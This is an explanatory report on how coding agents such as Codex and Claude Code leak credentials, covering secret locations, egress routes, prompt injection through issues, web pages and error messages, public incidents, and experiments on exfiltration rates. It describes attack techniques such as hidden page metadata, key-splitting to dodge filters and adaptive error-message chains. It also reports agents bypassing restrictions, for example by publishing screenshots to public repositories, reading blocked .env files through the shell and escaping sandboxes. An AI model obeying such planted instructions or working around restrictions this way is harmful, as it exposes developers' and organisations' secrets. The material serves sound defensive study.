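# Internet access for coding agents and the leaking of secrets

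## What a coding agent holds and how it reaches the internet

A coding agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and change code over many steps. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two of the best known. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it on the developer's computer or on a machine in the cloud. Many tasks require secrets, which are values that grant access to something, such as a password, an access token, a private key or an API key (the string a program sends to an online service to identify the account it is using). Many tasks also require a network connection. An agent with both can send a secret to someone who should not have it, which security engineers call exfiltration.

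Often nobody decides to give the agent these secrets. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes coding agents as running command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. The agents therefore have access to any secrets the user can already reach. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists typical examples: an SSH key for logging in to servers, a token for the code-hosting site GitHub, a cloud provider's login profile, and a token for publishing packages. These are bearer secrets, so anyone with a copy of one can use it from any machine, for anything it permits.

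### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported in a GitHub issue, a public post attached to a project. The program that calls the model first assembles a prompt. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), Codex's prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and, last, the request itself. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times for a single user request. The model's working context is everything it can see at a given moment, including opened files and command output.

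The agent first fetches the issue from GitHub, sending a token if the project is private, and text written by a stranger enters its context. It then searches the source code. If the bug concerns a database connection, the agent may well open the configuration file that holds the database password, and its next call to the model then sends the password to the model's provider.

The fix needs a new package, a ready-made piece of code from a public registry. The package manager downloads the package's files from the registry and may run an installation script that came with them. The script can open files and network connections, but only the installer's printed output reaches the model's working context.

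The agent then runs the tests, which start the application. The application reads its keys from the environment and may connect to a real service. If a test fails, the agent needs to read the error message, which can include the address and password the program tried to use. Finally, the agent commits the change, pushes it to GitHub and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the new code. The changed files, commit message and description all leave the machine, and on a public project anyone can read them. Even though nothing has gone wrong in this example, a password has reached the model provider and a stranger's code has run in the same environment as the developer's keys.

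### Where the secrets sit

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) names two files that an attacker might get an agent to read: the .env file, where many projects keep their keys, and the file in the user's home folder that stores credentials for Amazon's cloud. A fuller list follows.

| Place | What it typically holds | How it reaches the working context |
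|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Keys and passwords that programs read when they start | A command lists them, or a crash report includes them |
| .env files | The same values, kept in the project folder | The agent opens the file or prints it from the shell |
| SSH and cloud credential files | Private keys for servers; access keys for cloud accounts | The agent reads files outside the project folder |
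| Git credentials | Tokens for downloading and pushing code | The agent inspects Git's settings, or a repository address contains the token |
| MCP configuration | Keys for each connected service | The agent opens the settings file to repair a connection |
| Command output and logs | Copies of any of the above | The program appends output automatically |
| Saved session transcripts | Whatever earlier sessions contained | A later session searches the folder |

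The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for giving agents extra tools. An MCP server is a program that supplies these tools, such as access to an issue tracker or a database, and it usually needs its own key. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on long-lived keys or tokens. Ganesan also cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them still valid.

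Command output is an overlooked way for secrets to reach a coding agent. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes credentials that a script prints to the screen and the model then ingests. Existing secret detectors don't cover this route because they look for strings in source code. Jha and colleagues report that debug logging was the largest of ten leakage patterns in one analysis of agent skills (add-on packages of instructions and scripts). Developers often print a variable to check it and then delete the line, but if an agent reads the output, the value remains in the conversation.

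Users also paste secrets into prompts themselves. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), drawn from 230,935 stored sessions of a security agent, describes the most common form: a line from a .env file with a brief instruction to continue from a failed run. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) trace how a key in the prompt is copied into conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error reports. Their employer sells a credential vault, but other companies' product documentation supports at least part of their account. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code keeps session transcripts in plain text on the user's disk for 30 days by default.

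An agent that can't open a file with one tool may try to read it with another. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison recounts a November 2025 demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor. Google's Antigravity coding tool blocked access to a .env file because the project's settings excluded it, so the model planned to print the file from the shell.

### The ways out

Outbound traffic, or egress, is any message from the agent's environment to the network. The shell is the least restricted channel, since one command can upload a file to any server the machine can reach. Installing a package contacts a registry and runs code from it. A Git push publishes everything in the commit, including any settings file the agent added without checking its contents.

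Built-in web tools can leak data even though they only read pages. Requesting a page sends its address to the server, and the server's owner can find any data contained in that address in the server's logs. Before Claude Code fetches a page, it also sends the site's hostname, but not the full address, to Anthropic to check against a blocklist. MCP servers add the channels their services offer, such as posting a comment or sending an email. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the possible ways to leak data "almost limitless" and gives as examples an image that loads from an outside server and a link that the user clicks.

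The call to the model provider is easy to overlook because the agent can't work without it. Bolin explains that Codex resends the full conversation history with each request so that the provider doesn't need to store any state between requests. If a password appears in tool output after the tenth of a task's 200 model calls, Codex sends it in each of the remaining 190, unless it first replaces the history with a shorter version to save space. Requests for later tasks in the same conversation include the history too.

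Sending data to the provider is disclosure rather than theft, because the developer chose the provider and the connection is encrypted. Anthropic's standard retention period for Claude Code data is 30 days for commercial customers and five years for consumers who allow training on their data. Claude Code separately sends error reports and usage statistics, and Anthropic says the statistics contain no code or file paths. A user who sends feedback through the program's own command also sends the full conversation, including code.

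A developer watching the agent's replies would miss most of this. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) recorded the network traffic of a test agent they had built to summarise web pages. The agent could send private data to an attacker's server and then return a harmless summary, so checking only the summary did not reveal the leak.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text, usually hidden in content the agent reads, that gets a model to follow instructions its user did not intend. In the task above, the stranger's issue is the obvious place for it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of an issue that looks like a bug report and includes a request to run a short script, which sends the project's latest commit to an outside server. NVIDIA lists other entry points, including pull requests, a project's Git history, instruction files written for agents, and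 replies from MCP servers.

The name "prompt injection" is modelled on SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that no equivalent exists for language models. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It has to infer whether a passage is an instruction or data, and it can infer wrongly.

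Developers label the parts of a prompt to show which text came from the user and which from a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that a text's style can outweigh its label inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because only the label varied, the classifier could learn only to detect the label. They then applied it to text that was written like a user's request but labelled as tool output. In three models, the classifier gave a probability of 79% to 88% that this text was the user's. The degree of confusion also predicted behaviour. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack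 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise treats labels and warnings as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary.

Code repositories make the problem harder than it is for, say, an agent that sorts invoices. An invoice shouldn't contain instructions, but a project's documentation is full of them, such as steps for installing packages, running commands and setting variables. Jha and colleagues observe that the distinction between instruction and data is inherently ambiguous here, because an agent that ignored every instruction in a repository could not build the software.

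Training has nonetheless made planted instructions much less effective. In a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three recent Claude models running in Claude Code's automatic approval mode. But the models still lack the separation between instructions and data that databases have, so a defender who relies on this behavior is betting that the next attacker's wording will also fail.

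### Three conditions for theft

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, says an attacker can use it to steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. If any one of the three is missing, planted instructions may still cause trouble, but they cannot make the agent send private data to the attacker.

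A useful coding agent tends to meet all three conditions because each is part of the job. The repository is often private, and so are the keys around it. Bug reports, package documentation and web pages are untrusted content, and it is hard to fix bugs without reading them. Installing packages and opening pull requests require communication. A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public issues that an attacker had filed, open the user's private repositories, and publish what it found there in a pull request.

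Making an agent safer therefore makes it somewhat less useful, and the disagreement is over which capability to give up. Willison generally finds it easiest to restrict the agent's ability to send data out. An agent that can reach only a few named sites can still do a good deal, but it cannot work on a private repository without access to it.

### Three sources of a leak

Willison's conditions describe theft by planted instructions. Secrets also escape in ways that involve no planted text.

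One way secrets leak is through the agent's own mistake, such as committing a file of keys or posting a screenshot with a token in it while doing what the user asked. This requires only access to private data and a way to send it out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that greater capability does not remove the risk, because stronger models make fewer errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

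Secrets can also leak because the agent follows an outsider's instructions. A model that recognised every such instruction would prevent all leaks of this kind.

It would not stop hostile code running in the same environment. A malicious package needs only the user's file permissions and an internet connection to read the .env file and upload it, without involving the model. Ganesan therefore treats a program that runs beside the agent as a different adversary from a person who controls text the agent reads.

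Real attacks can combine the two. *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's security researchers in which a repository contained ordinary-looking setup steps and no malicious code. When the agent followed the steps, it ran a command that fetched hostile code from elsewhere, and the attacker gained control of a shell with the developer's privileges. Willison raised a similar worry about the 720 failed attacks: if a package's documentation tells the agent to run a second package before the tests, and that second package steals data, it is hard to see what a check on the agent's actions would catch.

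Limits outside the model apply whatever the source of a leak. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files and network destinations a program can reach. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict both, since an agent with free network access could send out SSH keys, and an agent with free access to files could alter them to escape the sandbox and regain network access. An allowlist names the permitted destinations, and all others are blocked. A proxy is a program that receives outbound requests and forwards or refuses them, often by consulting an allowlist. Keeping a secret out of the sandbox altogether protects it better than these limits do, because neither a careless agent nor hostile code in the sandbox can then send it.

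These limits cover only some traffic and programs. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex provides but not tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own restrictions.

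## Leaks with no attacker: screenshots and settings files published on GitHub

In autumn 2026 two security companies searched public GitHub for private material that coding agents had helped to publish. Glow found screenshots of internal and unreleased software, and Apiiro found passwords and keys in a settings file. Neither company describes an attacker. The agents were doing ordinary work with their developers' accounts, and anyone who knew where to look could download the published files.

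### Screenshots for a code review

The cases in Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026, all start with a routine request. A developer asks an agent to change a program's interface and show reviewers how the screen looked before and after. A person would add the images to the pull request in a web browser, and GitHub would store them. Agents work from the command line, but GitHub's command-line tool had no way to attach an image.

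Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) describes the usual order of events. The agent first tries to upload the screenshots to a private repository under the developer's personal account. Either the upload fails, or it works but the reviewers can't open the images because they don't have access to the repository. The agent then creates a public repository in the same account and uploads the screenshots there, where the reviewers and everyone else can see them.

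Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 5 model. The researchers put a version of Minesweeper in a private repository and asked the agent to change the header colour and provide evidence that the result was acceptable. According to the agent's recorded reasoning, GitHub fetches the images in a pull request anonymously, so images stored in a private repository would appear broken. The agent therefore created a public repository for the two screenshots.

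In the same passage of reasoning, the agent says that the reviewers had to see the images and that the private repository had to contain only the game's single page. It notes that the repository is private but never considers whether the screenshots should be private too. The reviewers could have opened an ordinary link to an image file in the private repository, since they already had access to everything else there, but the single-page condition ruled that out. Glow leaves this condition out of its summary of the request, so it is hard to tell how far the set-up pushed the agent towards outside hosting. Even so, the agent could have stopped and told the developer that it had no private way to attach the images.

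Glow says this reasoning is representative of the agents at many of the affected organisations, but it quotes reasoning only from its own lab and does not say how many attempts ended in a public repository. The test shows that a recent model can publish images this way without prompting from an outsider, and the images on GitHub suggest that many agents did.

Glow counted more than 13,000 images from over 300 organisations, in more than 900 repositories. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* gives the number of organisations as 343. Glow doesn't name them, but says they include a frontier AI lab, a Fortune 500 travel company and one of the world's largest technology companies.

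In 93% of cases the images were in a repository an employee had created under their own username. Companies usually keep their code in a GitHub organisation, a shared account that the security team can audit, but employees' personal repositories are outside it. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checking a fix to an internal billing screen published a utility company's billing records in a personal repository. The images were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. Glow advises companies to start with everyone who has committed to their private repositories, including people who have since left, and to search those people's personal accounts.

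About a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. One financial services firm exposed its treasury console and a named client's withdrawal screen through the tool. Glow says that at several large organisations the agent found gitshot and used it to get around the missing feature. It is unclear from this how often the agent was using a tool that a developer had already chosen.

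At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began using the workaround to publish screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen of the agents had saved the method as a skill to use on every development ticket. An agent's mistake normally ends with the session, but the skill gave later sessions a procedure for repeating it. The agents uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

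These images are hard to search for. Images attached to a release, the part of a repository meant for finished versions of a program, don't appear in the list of files. Most secret scanners read text, so they can't detect a password that appears only in an image.

GitHub removed the original obstacle on 1 September 2026, when version 2.99.0 of its command-line tool added an option for attaching files to pull requests. Mynavi News notes that the option doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines. It also doesn't affect images that are already public. Because a missing feature elsewhere could produce the same result, Glow also advises companies to configure agents so that they can't work unattended, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*.

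Anthropic described other workarounds on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It said Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Glow mostly describes confidential business information and doesn't say how many images show a password or key. Mynavi News adds that Glow has not disclosed how it found or counted the images, or whether anyone else downloaded them.

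### Commands saved with their passwords

Apiiro's study, published on 5 November 2026, is about credentials themselves. Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands. Because the constant questions wear people down, it offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule to settings.local.json in a hidden folder inside the project. Claude Code later reads the rule and runs the command without asking.

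A rule can be a pattern, such as one that covers any run of the project's tests, or an exact command. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives the example of a command that requests a project's closed issues and contains an access token. A user who permanently approves that command also saves the token in plain text. The user does this without deciding to store a secret, because the prompt is only about permission to run the command.

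iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that Apiiro saw the same behaviour with two current models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributed it to Claude Code rather than to the model. A more careful model would help only if it stopped putting secrets into the commands it proposes. The human check is weak too. A developer writing on the security site ironPeak recalls glancing at each request for half a second before allowing it, and later discovering a committed settings file full of secrets.

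### Why the ignore rule stayed behind

Git leaves a file out of commits if the file's name is on an ignore list and no earlier commit included it. One such list, a file called .gitignore, is part of the project, so every copy of the project has it. Each user can also keep a global list on their own computer, which Git applies to all of their projects. According to Anthropic's documentation, Git ignores settings.local.json when Claude Code saves settings to it. Claude Code arranges this by adding an entry to the global list.

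That entry protects the file on only one computer. If the developer copies the whole project folder to a second machine, Git treats the settings file there like any other. The entry may also be missing on the first machine. According to menow.fr's *Claude Code*, the program adds it when it first writes the settings file inside a Git repository, but many people start a project in an ordinary folder and turn it into a repository later. If an earlier commit included the file, adding it to an ignore list won't remove it.

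A line in the project's own .gitignore would cover both the copied folder and the repository created late, because .gitignore would be in the same folder as the settings file. GitLab calls this the simplest fix and says Claude Code should have added the line.

Users had reported the problem long before Apiiro did. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) traces the complaints back to an August 2025 bug report in Claude Code's public repository. Users later reported that the program sometimes failed to add the ignore entry, and that it could write sensitive commands to another file that lacked this protection. All of these reports closed automatically after 60 days without activity, with no fix.

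### From 104,185 files to 1,122

Apiiro searched public GitHub for the settings file and then looked for secrets in the copies it found.

| What Apiiro counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Public copies of the settings file | 104,185, in 103,617 repositories |
| Copies with at least one real secret | 1,122, or about 1.1% |
| Distinct secrets in those copies | 1,379 |
| Distinct secrets in the wider search, which added older versions of the file, shared settings files and saved agent transcripts | 2,539, in 1,994 repositories |

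The wider total already includes the narrower one. More than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database. These were 379 database passwords and 122 administrative keys for the database service Supabase. Another 43 secrets were logins for public servers, and 23 were keys for Amazon's cloud. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were also affected. One, a database vendor, had exposed a management key for its own cloud. Another file held the owner password for a medical-records app's database.

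Apiiro classified the secrets by their format and context. It did not try to log in with them, which would have meant entering other people's systems. Some of the secrets may have expired before anyone could use them. One organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

Scanners would have prevented only part of this. When Apiiro ran two widely used open-source scanners over the 1,122 files, Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog 643, but both missed 215, nearly one in five. Apiiro, quoted in Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, explains that scanners look for the recognisable form of a key, such as a provider's prefix followed by a long random string. They can miss a database password that someone made up and typed into a command, because it looks like any other word.

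The same file has also leaked through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. In April 2026 the security firm Lakera examined roughly 46,500 packages there. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of them contained the settings file, and that 33 of those files, in 30 packages, held live credentials. That is about one file in 13, compared with roughly one in 90 in Apiiro's search. The two firms searched different places and may have counted secrets differently, so neither figure is a general rate for the file. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* says the developer Kirill Efimov was the first to notice the file in published packages.

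### Anthropic's reply

Apiiro shared its research with Anthropic before publishing it. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, then replied on the discussion site Hacker News. He said that Claude Code had historically not removed secrets from what it saves because many good tools exist for that, and that the team was looking into options, including basic secret scanning inside Claude Code. He also advised people to turn on the scanning that GitHub and other hosts offer.

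Cherny argued that Claude Code makes Git ignore the file when it creates it, so the exposed copies must have been "manually created and checked in". But in Apiiro's data, 539 of the 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets had a commit that changed the file and listed Claude as a co-author. A developer may have chosen what went into those commits, for example by telling the agent to commit everything in the folder, but the agent still took part, so manual work can't be the full explanation. Cherny's argument also doesn't cover a file that Claude Code created on one machine and a developer then copied to another.

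His other recommendation was auto mode, in which classifiers handle routine permission questions so that users maintain fewer lists of permitted commands. When a reader pointed out that auto mode can also save sensitive commands, Cherny agreed and said the team was considering improvements. Apiiro advises developers to keep each secret in an environment variable and put only the variable's name in the command, which keeps the secret out of saved rules in either mode. Anyone whose file has already been public should replace every credential it ever held, because deleting the file leaves copies in Git's history and in other people's forks.

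### Why permitting GitHub permits the leak

A domain filter checks the name of the server an agent is connecting to against an allowlist. An agent working on a GitHub project needs GitHub's domains on that list to push changes or open pull requests. Every GitHub leak described here went to those same domains, so the filter would have let them all through.

In Glow's cases, the agent sent the images to the wrong place on the right website. A filter that sees only the server's name can't distinguish creating a public repository from opening a pull request in a private one, because encryption hides the account, the repository's name and the setting that makes it public. Blocking the first and allowing the second requires a control that can tell GitHub's operations apart. One option is to give the agent a token that can write only to the project's own repository, so that GitHub rejects any request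 to create another.

A narrower token would not have stopped the settings files from leaking, because they went to the project's proper repository in an ordinary push and only their content was a problem. Some developers probably pushed the files themselves from a normal terminal, where the agent's network filter doesn't apply.

GitLab, a code host similar to GitHub, recommends checks on the server that receives the code. Customers on paid plans can set a rule that rejects any push adding the settings file, in any folder and on any branch. The rule doesn't apply to changes to a file that the repository already tracks, so customers have to remove existing copies first. A separate check searches the content of each push for tokens, whatever the file's name.

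These leaks are examples of a wider problem with permitted services. Any site that accepts uploads can receive a secret, and so can the model provider.

### A whole configuration file, ten times

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a leak that NordLayer, a network security company, found with its monitoring product AI Scout. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine some proposed changes. The project's instructions told the assistant to get a GitLab token from a configuration file, which also contained production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in each of 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an outside AI service.

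Then the assistant found that the file was missing from a fresh copy of the project, so it listed all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. Afterwards it correctly told the user that it had leaked secrets into the session's output and recommended replacing them, but the provider had already received the values.

The task needed one secret, and the assistant sent all of them because they were in the same file. Vakaris Noreika, a cybersecurity expert at NordLayer, says engineers often tell assistants to fetch credentials directly, and that agents don't retain rules from one session to the next. This lack of memory would explain why the same thing happened ten times. A reminder to be careful would therefore have to go into the project's standing instructions, which in this case had sent the assistant to the file. Keeping the GitLab token in a separate file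 would have limited the damage in the first ten sessions, but not when the assistant listed the environment variables.

In NordLayer's second incident, the agent showed less initiative than TechRadar's account suggests. A company's MCP connection appeared to block an assistant from the company's internal documentation pages. An employee had the idea of going around the restriction and asked whether a new API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it would. Both incidents are single cases from a company that sells monitoring, and they do not show how common such behaviour is.

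### What the counts can and cannot show

Larger surveys also come from companies with something to sell, but their numbers can still be useful as minimums. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* describes a study by Hush Security of around 82,000 MCP configuration files. In 12% of the places where a credential belongs, the file contained what appeared to be the credential itself rather than a reference to it. GitHub's search covers only each repository's default branch, leaves out forks and limits the number of results, so Hush treats its figures as lower bounds. Hush did not test the credentials, and some may have been revoked.

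Fifty-five percent of the hardcoded secrets that Hush found had no format that identifies a vendor. Passwords got past the scanners in Apiiro's study for the same reason. Hush also checked earlier versions of 7,681 configurations that held credentials. In 243 of them, someone had removed a secret from the current file but left it in the history.

None of these studies can show how likely a given user or task is to cause a leak. Apiiro's 104,185 files had all become public, so its 1.1% is the share of published files with secrets, not the share of Claude Code users who exposed one. Apiiro could not count the files that the ignore rule kept off GitHub. Glow likewise has no figure for agents that handled screenshots properly. Public searches also miss leaks inside companies. According to TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025*, the security company GitGuardian found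 that internal repositories were six times as likely as public ones to contain hardcoded secrets.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 3.2% of the public commits developers made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits on GitHub. GitGuardian warns against reading this gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers remain in control of what they commit.

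Larger commits could explain the whole difference. Suppose a typical commit has a 1.5% chance of containing a secret, and an agent's commit holds as much code as two typical ones. If the chances are independent, the agent's commit has about a 3.0% chance of containing a secret, even though each line is no more likely to contain one. Agents' commits may not be that much larger, but a rate per commit can't rule it out.

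Developers may also use agents for different kinds of work. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026) argues that faster coding produces credentials faster. Developers use agents to start projects, connect services and try out API calls, and they commit working prototypes before anyone has decided where to store the keys. A commit that fixes a spelling mistake counts equally in the baseline, but it has almost no chance of leaking a key. Less experienced programmers may also rely on agents more, and they might have committed their keys even without an agent.

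GitGuardian found 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits in 2025, up 34% from the year before, the largest rise in the report's history. But the number of public commits rose by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The growth in commits is enough to explain the record rise in secrets, though agents may have made some of the code worse.

To show that the agent itself causes leaks, a study would have to compare similar developers doing the same tasks with and without it, with access to the same keys. An agent could raise the leak rate by copying a key into code to make a test pass, or lower it by suggesting an environment variable when a hurried developer would not have used one. GitGuardian's two percentages combine both effects with the differences between the developers and projects.

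## Tests of how often agents send secrets out when told to

Experiments can show how likely an agent is to leak a secret, which a count of leaked files can't. Researchers put a secret in a test environment, tell an agent to send it out, and count how often it does. The results range from no leaks in 50 runs to 24 leaks in 25 runs. They depend on who gives the instruction, where it appears, which model is running and how many attempts the attacker gets.

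### A prompt pasted by the user

In February 2026, a researcher playing the attacker in an internal Anthropic security exercise emailed an employee a prompt and asked the employee to run it, as a colleague might ask for a favour. The employee pasted it into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like ordinary task instructions, but the setup steps included a request to read the file of Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. When Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

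Many defences against prompt injection compare the agent's actions with the user's request. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the agent opens a credentials file, the mismatch is a warning sign. Here there was no mismatch, because the user's own prompt told the agent to open the file. Anthropic says its classifiers had no anomaly to detect, and that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

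Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's network and file access work in this situation. This is a little too strong, since a model could also refuse to send credentials to an unfamiliar address no matter who asks. A later experiment tested a roughly similar policy against a different attack and found that it stopped most of the attacks but also blocked a good deal of legitimate work.

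Twenty-five runs of one prompt are enough to show that the result was not luck. If the runs were independent, the true success rate is probably between about 80% and 99.9%. That range applies only to this prompt, with the settings and unnamed model Anthropic used. The exercise also doesn't measure how often employees would paste in a stranger's prompt, since it describes only one who did.

The prompt caused a further problem when Anthropic's staff shared it on Slack for discussion. Someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack, so the text could now reach them without a user pasting it. The staff added a canary string, a unique marker that would show up if an agent picked up the text.

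### Instructions hidden in a web page

An attacker who can't persuade a user to paste a prompt can put the instruction in something the agent reads. Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, tested this with their web-page summariser. The user always made the same harmless request, to summarise a page. The program automatically fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the model's context, which already contained a fake API key. The page contained an instruction to include the key in a web request, presented as a routine check. A page's description is normally invisible to the person reading the page, so the user might never see an instruction placed there.

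The researchers put the instruction in one of four places: the title, the description, the main text or the text of a link. They delivered the page either directly or through a chain of redirects, and they told the agent to send the key either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in all.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88.1%. (The 0.89 in the paper's abstract is the rate for redirected pages alone.) It never did so in 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, or about 400 of the 423, the agent's final answer looked harmless.

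Splitting the key made the attack less reliable. The paper's results for each combination add up to 238 of 240 runs in which the agent contacted the server when told to send the whole key, and 185 of 240 (77%) when told to send it in pieces. The longer instructions gave a small model more chances to make mistakes. A run counted if any request reached the server, so the attacker may have received the complete key in fewer than 77% of the split runs.

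Splitting a key helps the attacker because a four-character piece looks like ordinary usage data, and a filter that searches for complete keys won't recognise it. By the paper's measure, the share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. The size of this drop is doubtful because, for split keys, the paper gives a lower figure for the first three requests (15.8%) than for the first request alone, which is impossible under its own definition.

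Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment favoured the attacker. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The key was already in its context, so the agent never had to find or open a file, and its standing instructions explained only how to call tools. The 88% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a current coding agent. The researchers argue that stronger models might do worse because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's, but later results for Anthropic's models suggest the opposite.

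### The same words in three places

In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker writes the error messages that a coding agent has to read. In their scenario, one team runs an application's backend, which stores and serves data, and a second team's agent is trying to repair a failing test that calls it. The attacker controls the backend but has no access to the second team's files or keys. The agent does have access to them, and it reads whatever the backend returns. In the error message, the attacker blames the failure on a missing setup step and tells the agent to carry it out, which might mean reading a key and sending it to a given address.

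The researchers built a small to-do list application in four programming languages and tried ten attacks on five models, with 15 trials of each combination. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. Several attacks only collected network details or changed local files. Of the two that stole credentials, the one aimed at an SSH key succeeded in 98.0% of trials and the one aimed at an API key in 94.0%. This test is harder than Lan and colleagues' because the agent had to fetch the key itself, and a trial counted as a success only if the exact fake key reached the test server.

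In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues kept the attacker's text byte-for-byte identical and changed only where the agent read it. They always told the agent to look where the text was, so that the text entered its context every time. Each percentage below combines three attacks and is based on 45 trials.

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
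| A log file about the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error returned in response to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The difference was even larger for the attack on the API key, which never worked from the document but worked in 93.3% of trials from the error message, with both models. One plausible reason is that a document is background reading, whereas an error is a direct response to what the agent just did. The wording may also explain part of the gap, because the text was written as a message about a failed test and would look out of place in a document. Even so, testing an agent only with instructions planted in documents could make it look much safer than it is.

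These trials used mini-swe-agent, a simple research program for running models on coding tasks. Fu and colleagues also tried the Python version on two commercial products. Codex with GPT-5.4-mini carried out 61.3% of the attacks, compared with 84.7% for the same model in mini-swe-agent. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 carried out 58.7%, compared with 98.0% for that model in mini-swe-agent.

Credentials gained less protection than this average suggests, at least in Codex. The SSH attack succeeded there in 14 of 15 trials, the same as in the research program, and the API key attack succeeded in 13, down from 14. In Claude Code, the SSH attack fell from 15 successes to 9 and the API key attack from 14 to 8. The test server ran on the same machine as the agent, so these results don't show whether the products' limits on internet access would have stopped a key from leaving.

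Some of Codex's and Claude Code's resistance depended on how the attack was worded. Both did best against attacks that spelled out a suspicious command or file path. For three of these attacks, the researchers replaced the explicit commands with a general description of the goal. The success rate of an attack that collected the computer's list of user accounts then rose from 13.3% to 73.3% in Codex and from 0% to 40.0% in Claude Code. The other two attacks, which had never worked in either product, now succeeded in between a third and a half of trials. An attacker who can try several phrasings would find the ones that work better.

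An attacker who controls a running service can also react to what the agent does. In one test, error messages led the agent through three steps, from collecting network details to sending credentials, and each message depended on the agent completing the previous step. Three models completed all the steps in all 15 of their trials. In another test, the agent sent out its machine's network address and copied the attacker's instruction into a new test file. A fresh agent that ran the file did the same, and the instruction passed through five agents in a row.

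Fu and colleagues do not claim that their success rates would hold in production systems. Their application was tiny, and most of the models they tested date from 2025.

### Warnings in the prompt and limits outside it

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to follow instructions from outside. Lan and colleagues tested this against a version of their attack that otherwise worked every time, with 30 runs for each defence.

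| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A firm rule in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
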